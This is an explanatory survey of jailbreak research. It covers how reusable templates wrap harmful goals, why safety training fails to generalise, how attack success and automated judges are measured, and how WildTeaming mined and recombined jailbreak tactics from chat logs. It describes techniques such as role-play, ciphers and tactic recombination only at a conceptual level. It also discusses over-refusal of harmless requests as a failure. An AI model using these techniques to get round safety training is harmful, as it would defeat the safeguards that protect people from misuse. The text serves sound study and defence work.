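# Jailbreak templates and harmful goals: how attacks recombine and how far safety training generalises

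## What a jailbreak template is and how it differs from the harmful goal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained chat model to give help it would refuse if the user asked directly. Most jailbreaks have two parts. The harmful goal is the forbidden help the attacker wants, such as instructions for a crime. The template is the reusable text or method that surrounds or reshapes the goal, such as a fictional scene, a set of rules for the answer, or a cipher. Each template can be paired with many goals, and vice versa. This split matters for testing and training because it determines how many attacks a few templates and goals can produce, and what a model has to learn to resist an attack it hasn't encountered before.

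### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In doing so, the model learns languages, file formats, chemistry, slang and much else, some of it dangerous. Further training makes it an assistant that follows instructions, and safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) treats language modelling, instruction following and safety as three objectives that a single model has to serve at once.

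The usual method for the later stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. Raters favour a refusal if the request was for a weapon, but mark it down if the request was for a cake recipe. A variant called Constitutional AI, which *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) lists among the standard methods, uses written principles and model-generated critiques. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct jailbreaks themselves and train the model to refuse them.

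Refusal training does not delete what the model knows. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describe it as a way to make models resist misuse even when they have potentially dangerous knowledge. They add that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, and that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for a model to show it across the range of real uses. The model learns to refuse from a finite set of examples, and nobody writes a rule that covers every possible wording of a request for a bomb.

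### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's main user tries to get round restrictions on the model's outputs. Wei and colleagues' definition is more useful here because it compares two prompts. The first, P, states the harmful goal in plain words with no template. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, instead, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. An answer that fits P′ but not P does not count. In their example, a model explains how to make a bath bomb to someone who wanted a bomb.

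In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get around restrictions set by the company that made the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from prompt injection, where the attacker tries to get around the restrictions of an app built on the model, or plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

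### The slot in the middle

In its simplest form a template looks like this:

> [opening: sets a scene or a role] **[goal]** [closing: sets terms for the answer]

Only the text in the middle slot changes from one use to the next. One attacker might fill it with a request for help cheating in an online exam, and another with a request for help forging a prescription. The slot could also hold a request for a bread recipe, which would make the prompt odd but harmless. A model that refuses the bread prompt is reacting to the frame, since the request itself is harmless.

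Some templates do not surround the goal at all. A cipher replaces every letter of it, and a translation replaces every word. It helps to think of a template as an operation on a request, with the slot as the special case where the operation is "paste it in here". Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, write this as

x = w(d(I)),

which reads from the inside out. I is the underlying intent, d(I) is the direct request that expresses it, w is the template (they say "wrapper"), and x is the prompt that reaches the model. Role-play is one choice of w and a cipher is another.

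Papers use different terms for the two parts but make much the same observation. The goal is also called the intent or the behaviour, and the template is also called the wrapper, the framing or the surface form. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking "a failure of invariance", in which the intent stays the same but the surface changes and the model's output moves away from refusal. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal model of goal and framing. It also borrows a comparison from the psychology of human choice, where people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality" although both report the same fact.

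A tactic is a single persuasive or structural device, such as assigning the model a character or restricting the style of its reply, and a template usually combines several. An attack family is a group of templates that rely on the same kind of device, such as role-play or encoding. NIST sorts jailbreaks in roughly this way and leaves goals out of its classification because the techniques are often common to different kinds of misuse and different kinds of model. Earlier research on fooling neural networks mostly dealt with attacks on one input at a time, but Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks can be "input-agnostic", meaning that somebody can write the attack before knowing what it will be used to ask.

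The distinction between template and goal does not fit every attack neatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a strategy that breaks a harmful task into innocuous-looking pieces and spreads them over separate conversations. No single prompt contains the goal, and the reusable part is a plan of work that does not appear in the text.

### Three degrees of separation

How cleanly template and goal come apart varies a lot from attack to attack.

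A fixed template is completely separate from the harmful goal, so anyone can paste a goal into its slot without reading the rest. *Objective Matters* (2026), a study of how different kinds of fine-tuning affect safety, uses several such attacks, including an invented persona and an instruction that routes the request through a translation. It describes each attack as a deterministic map from an original prompt x to a modified prompt x′. The same x always gives the same x′, whichever model is targeted, and the attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

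The template and the goal are less cleanly separated when the attacker, or a second language model working for the attacker, rewrites the template around each goal. Wu and colleagues use wrappers of this kind to build training data for a defence. The wording may change to suit each request as long as the wrapper keeps its role. For example, a fictional-scene template might become a heist story for a burglary and a hospital drama for a drug. The two prompts would share almost no sentences but use the same device. A defender who searches incoming prompts for a known string will catch a fixed template but miss one that is rewritten for each goal.

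Some attacks have no reusable part. For example, a program might search for a sequence of characters that makes a model answer one particular request, or a person might revise a prompt dozens of times until the model answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* notes that the sequences found by such a search often look like gibberish. They may have no effect when the goal changes.

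Attacks found by automated search can still fall outside this last group. NIST describes searches for prefixes or suffixes that produce a compliant answer regardless of what the rest of the prompt contains, and these are fixed templates. The classification depends on whether the search rewarded success on one goal or on many. NIST also distinguishes universal attacks, which work across separate queries, from transferable attacks, which work on models other than the one they were found on. For templates, a universal jailbreak is one attack strategy that works across most or all of the goals in a test set, though it may work on only one model.

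### The arithmetic of recombination

Suppose a tester has 50 templates and 200 goals, which makes 250 parts to write and store. Putting every goal into every template gives 50 × 200 = 10,000 prompts. One new template adds 200 more, and one new goal adds 50. In general, T templates and G goals take T + G pieces of writing and yield T × G prompts, so the number of prompts grows faster than the amount of writing.

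The 10,000 is an upper limit, and the number of working attacks will be smaller, often far smaller. Many pairings are incoherent. For example, a frame that presents the request as a chemistry lesson doesn't suit a goal about threatening letters. Farzam and colleagues likewise note in their theory that goal and framing are not fully independent, because some combinations don't form a valid prompt. Other pairings are coherent but fail because the model refuses or answers a different question. Well-known templates also become less effective over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of several published strategies and notes that many leading models now resist most of them, while people keep finding new ones.

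Defenders also combine requests with wrappers to produce training data. Wu and colleagues put 250 harmful requests through seven wrapper families to get 1,750 training examples, and put 500 harmless requests through the same seven to get another 3,500. In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues paired each of 30 attack methods with each of 32 harmful requests, for a total of 960 combinations.

Templates can also come from recombining tactics. Ten tactics allow 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty combinations, ignoring order and wording. These counts are again upper limits, because some tactics interfere with each other. But Wei and colleagues suspected that combinations of simple attacks would be the hardest kind to defend against. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) is based on a similar hypothesis, that techniques a model resists individually may succeed together.

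The 10,000 prompts combine 50 templates with 200 goals, so they should not be counted as 10,000 separate dangers. They form a grid with a row for each template and a column for each goal. How much a training example helps a defender depends on what the model learns from it. If the model learns to refuse only that exact pairing, it blocks one prompt. If it learns to refuse the template, it blocks a whole row of 200 prompts, but it also refuses harmless requests written in the same form. If it learns to recognise the goal in any wording, it blocks a column of 50 prompts and will still refuse that goal when someone writes a 51st template. These are idealised cases, and real training will fall somewhere among them.

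### Two reasons why templates carry over

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails, and both predict that a template can work for more than one goal. Models might instead have refused each goal on its merits, in which case each jailbreak would have worked for only one goal.

They call the first "competing objectives". A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, but some prompts prevent it from doing all three. An attacker can write such prompts deliberately by adding instructions that a refusal would violate. These instructions look harmless on their own, and earlier training penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. Pretraining also makes a refusal less likely once a response has begun to comply, because ordinary text rarely switches from complying to refusing partway through.

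The conflict goes back to the quantity that training maximises. Wei and colleagues cite the objective behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited. In outline it is

score = human approval − β × (distance from the pretrained model) + γ × (skill at predicting pretraining text),

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Those terms keep the model fluent and capable. They also mean that a refusal always has something to outweigh, even while safety training is under way.

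All of this pressure comes from the text around the slot, so it stays the same when one harmful goal is replaced with another. A template of this kind should therefore work across many goals, though presumably least well on those the model has been most strongly trained to refuse.

They call the other failure mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so the model has abilities that safety training never touched. For example, it may be able to follow instructions in a cipher or a rarely used language but have no habit of refusing them, because it has never seen a refusal in that form. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) built a small artificial version of this situation. Its model learns tasks that each have more than one name, and the safety data include one name and leave out another, so the model practises refusing under only the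 first even though the operation is the same under both.

Reusability follows even more directly here because a cipher can encode any text. If the safety data included no encoded text, it included no encoded examples of any harmful goal.

Safety training can also fail to cover a harmful goal, rather than a template. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) defines mismatched generalisation in terms of unsafe content that pretraining included and safety training left out. Where such a gap exists, an attacker may be able to request the content directly, without a template.

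The two failures need different fixes. Broader safety data should shrink the gaps behind mismatched generalisation, at least until the model gains a new ability, but it would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict is part of what training optimises. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that making models larger would fix neither failure, and might worsen the mismatch by adding abilities faster than safety training could cover them.

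Both remain hypotheses about causes. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of the commercial models they attacked, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The two categories also don't cover every attack. Machine-optimised gibberish doesn't fit well in either, and the 2025 taxonomy puts it in a separate group and adds another for mixed attacks. NIST nevertheless adopted the two categories for manually written jailbreaks, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* was still building on them in April 2026.

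### Goals or templates?

The central question in this research is whether safety training teaches a model to recognise the harmful goal or only the templates it has seen.

The second possibility is a concern because of how developers collect training data. They need examples of a failure before they can train against it, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes adversarial training as a game of "cat and mouse". Those examples are jailbreaks, so they all contain harmful requests. If a certain role-play frame appears in the training data only around harmful requests, the model can score perfectly by refusing whenever the frame appears, without attending to the goal. Wu and colleagues call such cues "refusal shortcuts". Their remedy is to put harmless requests in the same wrappers, so that the wrapper alone no longer predicts the correct response.

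A shortcut of this sort causes two kinds of error. The model refuses the bread recipe because the request comes in a familiar frame. This is over-refusal, the rejection of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The model also helps with the burglary because the frame is new. A model that had learned to recognise the goal would provide the recipe and refuse to help with the burglary. Intermediate outcomes are also possible, and perhaps more likely. For example, a model might recognise burglary inside any story but miss it in a cipher. In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* listed as an open question whether robustness to one category of attack brings robustness to the others.

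*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have made the safeguards of leading models significantly harder to get round, and in the same passage calls adversarial training a standard but flawed defence. A model could become harder to attack by learning thousands of templates or by learning to recognise the harmful goal. If a test reuses templates from training, either could explain a lower attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge rates as giving the harmful help requested. Distinguishing between them requires a test on templates, goals or combinations of the two that developers kept out of training. The test also needs harmless requests in the same templates, to show whether the model is refusing the template itself.

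## How attack success is measured across templates and goals

The grid of templates and goals is also a convenient way to lay out test results, if each cell records whether that pairing got the harmful help out of the model. Here is an invented example with three templates and four goals:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | works | works | fails | fails |
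| Template B | fails | fails | works | fails |
| Template C | fails | fails | fails | works |

Four of the twelve pairings work, so the mean attack success rate is 33%. It would be just as true to report that the best template reaches 50%, that every goal falls to some template, or that no template is universal. These figures answer different questions:

| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
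| Mean over all cells | 33% | How often does a randomly chosen template work on a randomly chosen goal? |
| Best single row | 50% | How much can someone do with one copied template? |
| Columns with at least one success | 100% | Can someone who tries every template get help with a given goal? |
| Rows that succeed throughout | 0 of 3 | Does any one template unlock everything in the test? |

The mean success rate depends heavily on which templates the tester includes. Adding nine old templates that no longer work on any goal lowers it from 33% to 8%, though the model is as easy to attack as before. An extra template can raise but never lower the share of goals for which at least one template works, so a tester with 900 templates will tend to make a model look worse than a tester with ten would. None of these figures means much unless the size of the grid is reported with it.

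The best-row figure may also overstate Template A's success, because its 50% comes from the same four goals used to pick it as the best. Part of its lead may be luck, and it could do worse on four new goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by distinguishing the prompts an attacker uses to build a jailbreak from the prompts on which a tester scores it. The two sets may overlap, and readers need to know whether they do. A success rate also doesn't show whether ten working templates use ten ideas or one idea in ten wordings, so WildTeaming, a project that mined jailbreak tactics from real chats, measures diversity as well.

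In practice, the grid of templates and goals can be very large. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 912 strategies with 125 harmful requests to get 114,000 prompts. They gave scores to the prompts themselves, based partly on how much of the original request's meaning each one kept.

### One attempt or many

Each cell is better described by a success rate than by a yes or no, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. If a pairing works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

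That calculation needs the success rate for one particular pairing, but papers often give an average over many. An average of 5% could mean that attacks succeed one time in twenty for every goal, or that they always succeed for one goal in twenty and never for the rest. In the second case, fifty attempts per goal would still succeed for only 5% of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues measured how success varied between prompts in an experiment with 100 harmful requests. When they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, the average success rate on a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the chances of success for individual prompts varied much more. Two models with the same single-attempt average could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist repeated attempts.

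Chouldechova and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers compare rates that don't measure the same thing. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More data would not fix that comparison. They want jailbreak researchers to specify the kinds of goals that matter, what counts as success, and the conditions the attacker works under, including the attacker's knowledge and resources. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, at least states its unit for jailbreaks clearly, as the chance of a break within one attempt. A persistent attacker's chance will usually be higher, but the single-attempt figure alone isn't enough to work out how much higher.

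### Deciding whether an answer counts

Sampling ten replies to each of 114,000 prompts would produce over a million replies. People can't read that many, so researchers mostly rely on an automated judge.

The crudest grading method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success, so even gibberish can pass as a successful attack. Another method uses a harm classifier, a model trained to label replies as harmful or harmless. Many researchers instead ask a general chat model for a grade, sometimes with a rubric that splits the grade into parts. The StrongREJECT rubric, for example, covers whether the attacked model refused, how specific its reply is and how convincing it is.

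Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort replies into five grades. The model may refuse, answer something irrelevant, stay on the subject but too vaguely to be useful, give instructions that are wrong, or give help that is detailed and correct. Only the last grade counts as a success. They ran five published attacks on four models with 200 harmful requests, and five graduate students settled the human verdict by majority vote. Averaged over the twenty combinations of attack and model, the success rates come out like this:

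| Scoring method | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 70% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 39% |
| HarmBench classifier | 36% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 21% |
| Human graders | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues' five-grade judge | 10% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2% |

The ranking of the attacks also depends on the judge. One of the five hides the request in a coding and decryption task. It ranks first under refusal-phrase matching, at 91% on average, but last under human grading, at 6%. On one model the two methods gave 94% and 2%. Liu and colleagues explain that weaker models struggle with the task, and many of their replies are neither refusals nor useful to an attacker.

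The paper's own judge compares each reply with a reference that lists what a real answer must cover. Without the reference, the judge's average rose from just under 10% to 18.5%, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the reference. The test was not independent, because the method's designers ran it. The target models were also old by 2026, so the 11% is weak evidence about current ones. The disagreement between judges is harder to dismiss, because they all scored replies from the same attacks on the same models.

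Even with finer grading, evaluators must decide what counts as success. Liu and colleagues count a recipe that wouldn't work as a failed attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, human labellers marked a reply as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even when the instructions were wrong. Both rules are defensible. If a model tries to explain how to make a bomb but gets the chemistry wrong, its safety training hasn't stopped it, and a more capable model might get the chemistry right. But someone who wants to know how much danger a jailbreak creates today has good reason to give the faulty recipe little weight. Success rates based on different rules are not directly comparable.

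### When the judge is wrong

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. Together they determine how far the reported figure strays from the truth:

reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured judges' precision and recall on 596 replies that people had already labelled. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Dividing recall by precision shows that, for every 100 harmful replies, the classifier would report about 117 and the chat model with the lowest recall would report six or seven.

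Both papers favour correcting a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful replies that the judge missed, so the corrected figure equals the true rate times recall. That is close enough to the true rate with Gao's classifier, but with a judge that misses 94% of harmful replies, it would be even further from the true rate than the raw figure. This is a good reason to publish recall too, as Gao recommends.

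Precision also changes with the attack. If a judge catches every harmful reply and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, 95% of its flags are correct when half of all replies are harmful, but only 29% are correct when 2% of replies are harmful. The same judge therefore overstates the success rate of weak attacks far more than that of strong ones, and a precision figure measured on one attack may be very inaccurate for another.

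*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges under these harder conditions, using 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models, several attacks and about 6,600 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier's scores on answers to direct requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Moving the threshold for calling a reply harmful did not fix the problem, nor did pooling several judges, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

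These results and Gao's can both hold because the samples differ. The audit's labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The coin-flip result therefore describes hard cases, not the error rate over all replies. Hard cases still matter a lot for comparing attacks, because a reported success is by definition a reply that some judge flagged.

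False alarms accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one "success". One attack in the audit resubmits each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. On the smallest model, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. It also recommends restricting tests to goals that judges handle more consistently. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 goals raised average accuracy to 70%, but excluded harms that are difficult to judge.

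### When the goal changes along the way

Even a perfect judge of harmfulness would fill in some cells wrongly, because templates that rewrite a request can change its goal. Liu and colleagues found an attack that tended to turn a request about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft. In another of their examples, a request about physical assault produced a reply about assault on the internet. The reply was harmful and several judges would count it, but it belongs in the column for a different goal.

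This kind of drift can push the results in either direction. It inflates the success rate if the model resists the new goal less than the original, since the tester records a success against a goal that was never tested. It can deflate the rate if the rewritten request is too vague to elicit a harmful answer. It can also make a sound model look faulty. If the rewritten request is harmless, the model should answer it, but a judge that relies on the original wording or on alarming vocabulary may mark the answer as a breach.

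The obvious precaution is to score the reply against the original request and ignore the modified one, as Wei and colleagues' definition does. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw the original request for each reply. Hossain and colleagues check earlier, by comparing the rewritten prompt with the original before any model answers. That catches some drift with little effort, but similar wording is only a rough guide to similar purpose, and a reply can stray from the original request even when the prompt has not.

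### Five ways to hold something out

So far the grid has described a model as it stands. To find out what safety training taught the model, a tester has to know which cells it trained on. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests using templates A and B and goals 1, 2 and 3, but leaves out the pairing of B with goal 3. Template C and goal 4 never appear. The twelve cells then fall into five groups:

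| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | seen pairing | seen pairing | seen pairing | seen template, new goal |
| Template B | seen pairing | seen pairing | new pairing of seen parts | seen template, new goal |
| Template C | new template, seen goal | new template, seen goal | new template, seen goal | both new |

The developer hopes for refusals everywhere, but a refusal is worth more as evidence in some cells than in others.

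A refusal in the cells the model trained on shows only that training worked on those prompts, since the model could refuse them just by memorising five prompts. A failure to refuse there would be more informative, because a model that can't refuse its own training examples is unlikely to do better in other cells.

If the model refuses the new pairing, template B with goal 3, the result rules out reliance on memorised prompts but shows little else. The training data included template B with other harmful requests and goal 3 inside template A, so recognising either one is enough to refuse. A model that had learned only what its training templates look like could therefore do well on new pairings, which makes recombining known templates and goals a fairly easy test.

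Putting goal 4 in template A or B tests whether refusal extends to a new kind of harm. But the model could be refusing the template rather than the goal, so the tester also needs a harmless control, such as the bread recipe in the same template.

Template C with goals 1 to 3 is the most direct test of whether the model recognises a goal in any wording, because the model can't rely on a familiar template. A refusal could still have a simpler explanation. If A and C are both role-plays, the model may have learned something about role-play in general, so a stricter test holds out a whole attack family. If C includes the goal word for word, the model may be reacting to a few telltale words, which a paraphrase or a cipher would remove. A model that has learned to refuse anything unusual will refuse template C whatever it contains, so the harmless control is needed here too.

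The cell where both the template and the goal are new most closely resembles an attack that nobody anticipated. A failure there is also the hardest to interpret, because it could come from the template, the goal or the combination. The neighbouring cells help to separate these causes. If the model refuses goal 4 in familiar templates and refuses goals 1 to 3 in template C, but complies with goal 4 in template C, then it generalises to new templates and to new goals separately, but not to both at once.

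All five conditions need two baselines. The first is the same grid measured before the extra training, because a model that already refused goal 4 did not learn to refuse it from that training. The second is an extra row with no template, which Chouldechova and colleagues treat as the special case of an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged. If the model answers goal 4 when asked directly, its answer inside template C is evidence of a gap in what it refuses, not of the template's strength.

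Only someone who knows the training data can sort the cells this way. An outside tester may believe a template is new to a commercial model when the developer trained the model on it months ago.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test applies attacks that the tester chose in advance. For example, the v0.5 jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, first gives a system a baseline safety grade on ordinary test prompts, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and reports the drop in performance as a "Resilience Gap". Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques and whether models still answer harmless requests.

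Tests of this sort are easy to repeat, and they use the same attacks on every model. If a template that has been on public forums for a year still works on a model, that is enough to show the model is vulnerable, without testing more sophisticated attacks.

A good result is much weaker evidence. If the developer trains the model in the first grid to recognise and refuse templates A, B and C, every cell reads "fails", and the mean, the best row and the share of goals achieved with at least one template all drop to zero. An attacker who sees the refusals can then write template D. The test estimated how the model does against templates like those on the list, but the attacker isn't limited to that list and has good reason to look for what it missed. Held-out templates only reduce the problem, because the tester still chose them before seeing how the model would respond. Gray Swan keeps its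 test items private so that they stay out of training data, which guards against memorisation but not against new kinds of attack.

In an adaptive test, a person or program reads the model's replies and revises the attack. The useful measure is then how much effort success takes, in attempts, hours or money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Cost can be used to compare models even if they all break eventually, but it depends on who is attacking. When one team fails to break a model within its budget, a more skilled team might have found a cheaper attack that worked.

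### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Attack success rates usually give every harmful goal the same weight, though a template that extracts insults is less serious than one that extracts working malware. Developers and outside testers often disagree about how serious a particular finding is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release.

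In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores each jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale is modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Scope is the criterion closest to breadth along a row of the grid, which is the number of goals that one template reaches.

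Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity scale, which covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks and includes breadth in the rating. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct offensive tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a running attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Breadth counts partly because a real attack often takes several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. Developers also look for breadth when they offer bounties for universal jailbreaks.

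If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it gets the lowest level, however broad it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. One that leads a model to the same flaw today rates zero for capability gain because every scanner detects it, although a success-rate grid would count both jailbreaks as successes.

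The draft also lets reviewers raise a rating above the calculated level, but never lower it. For example, they can raise it when a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

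## Collected jailbreak prompts and the tests built from them

When testers build a grid of jailbreak templates and harmful goals, the goals are easy to write but the templates are harder to find. One source is what ordinary people have typed into chatbots. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) drew on two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been instructed to attack the chatbots.

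### Separating the tactics from the request

The researchers began with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply as harmful. They sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 prompts whose answers a safety classifier judged harmful. They expected Tulu2 to refuse a plain harmful request, so a prompt that got an answer probably contained more than a plain request.

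They read about 200 of these prompts by hand and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then did the rest of the labelling. For each prompt, it wrote out the plain request, listed the tactics it found, and defined any that weren't already among the 35. This produced 105,438 uses of tactics, or about six per prompt.

Many of these were the same tactic under different names. To merge them, the researchers turned each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped definitions with similar embeddings. That reduced the 105,438 uses to 5,688 clusters. Role-play, coded language and fictional characters were common themes, but the twenty largest clusters made up only a small fraction of the total.

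The researchers also labelled prompts from three public safety-training datasets and found about two tactics per prompt, a third as many as in the chat logs. This suggests that public safety data in 2024 was much plainer than what users were writing. The chat logs also produced 5,688 clusters, against 66 to 84 for the training datasets, but this comparison is less fair because the logs supplied 16,854 prompts and each dataset only 500.

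### What the collection can and can't show

The count of 5,688 clusters depends on what GPT-4 counted as a tactic and on how similar two definitions had to be before they were merged. LMSYS-Chat-1M produced 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903. If the combined total comes from simply merging the two lists, only about 740 clusters appeared in both. It seems likely that many clusters are rare variants and that a third chat log would have added thousands more. It is also possible, though less likely, that the two groups of users really did behave that differently.

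Some of the original 35 tactics, such as asking politely, are barely attacks. Others describe the goal as much as the template. One of the 35 is making an unusual harmful request, and one of the dominant clusters is giving the model a sexual character, which is often the user's goal. The labels therefore mix template and goal to some extent before anyone recombines them.

The selection of prompts is a bigger limitation. The researchers kept only prompts that worked on Tulu2, so the failures are missing. A tactic that appears in 30% of the successful prompts might also appear in 30% of the failed ones, in which case it would make no difference. We therefore can't tell from the collection which tactics helped, only which ones people used. The selection probably also let in some plain requests. In a later test in the same paper, a model trained on the Tulu2 data answered 21% of the direct requests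 in HarmBench, a public set of harmful goals.

The logs are also old, so the tactics in them may be a poor guide to what works on current models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used a very different collection of 28 reusable jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers who had been working against deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 rely on ciphers, but the set was hand-picked, so it can't be used to estimate how common ciphers are among attackers in general.

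### Putting the parts back together

WildTeaming used its collection for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The procedure takes a harmful goal, draws a few tactics at random, and has a language model rewrite the plain request using them. One classifier rejects rewrites that have lost the original goal, and another rejects those that are no longer risky. After a rejection, the procedure tries a new rewrite.

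The 5,688 clusters of tactics form about 16.2 million possible pairs (5,688 × 5,687 ÷ 2). Combining each pair with each of the 159 HarmBench goals that the researchers used would give about 2.6 billion attacks, so any test can only sample them.

On Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, the two classifiers reduced the number of attempts per success from 3.6 to 2.5. The method found a working attack for 95% of goals with or without them.

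The draw wasn't entirely random, because every attack in the main tests contained one fixed tactic and only the others varied. When the researchers dropped the fixed tactic, the share of goals reached fell from 95% to 93% and the number of attempts rose to 3.4. The difference is modest, but it suggests that tactics aren't interchangeable. The researchers used the same procedure to produce WildJailbreak, a dataset for safety training.

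### One success or several

Most attack methods aim to find one prompt that works for each goal. A defender wants to know how many different prompts work, because blocking one may not block the others. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* therefore gave each method 30 attempts per goal and measured how often it found at least one distinct success, at least two, and so on up to five. The diversity score is the average of those five rates. Two attacks count as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75.

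The researchers compared WildTeaming with two other methods, PAIR and AutoDAN. In PAIR, a language model keeps revising a prompt after seeing the target's replies. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks written by people and evolves them.

| Method | Vicuna-7B: goals with a success | Vicuna-7B: diversity score | GPT-4: goals with a success | GPT-4: diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93% | 88% | 80% | 60% |
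| PAIR | 94% | 60% | 79% | 45% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 19% | not tested | not tested |

The three methods score about equally well against Vicuna on the usual measure, but their diversity scores differ widely. A method would get AutoDAN's 19% if it found one success for nearly every goal and almost never a second.

AutoDAN's successful prompts were also nearly identical across goals, with an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical text. They amounted to something close to a universal jailbreak, which might be very useful to an attacker but is a poor result for a tester who wants to find a broad range of weaknesses.

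The score measures differences in wording, not in method. Counting the tactics in the successful attacks on Vicuna gives a different order, with 55 clusters for WildTeaming, 36 for AutoDAN and 27 for PAIR. AutoDAN overtakes PAIR because a single long prompt can contain many tactics. All three counts are far below the collection's 5,688, which is a reason not to treat that total as the number of ways a model can fail.

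### Learning which pairings to try

Most random combinations of goals and tactics fail, particularly against a model that resists well. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced random pairing with a small neural network that learns from each result. They took 50,500 harmful goals and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming's data, which allow more than 8 trillion combinations of one goal and two tactics, counting each order of the tactics separately.

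In each round, the system draws 500 combinations at random, and the network estimates how likely each is to succeed. The system usually picks one with a high estimate, but sometimes tries one with an uncertain estimate to learn about unfamiliar combinations. A language model then writes the attack, the target replies, a safety classifier judges the reply, and the network adjusts its estimates.

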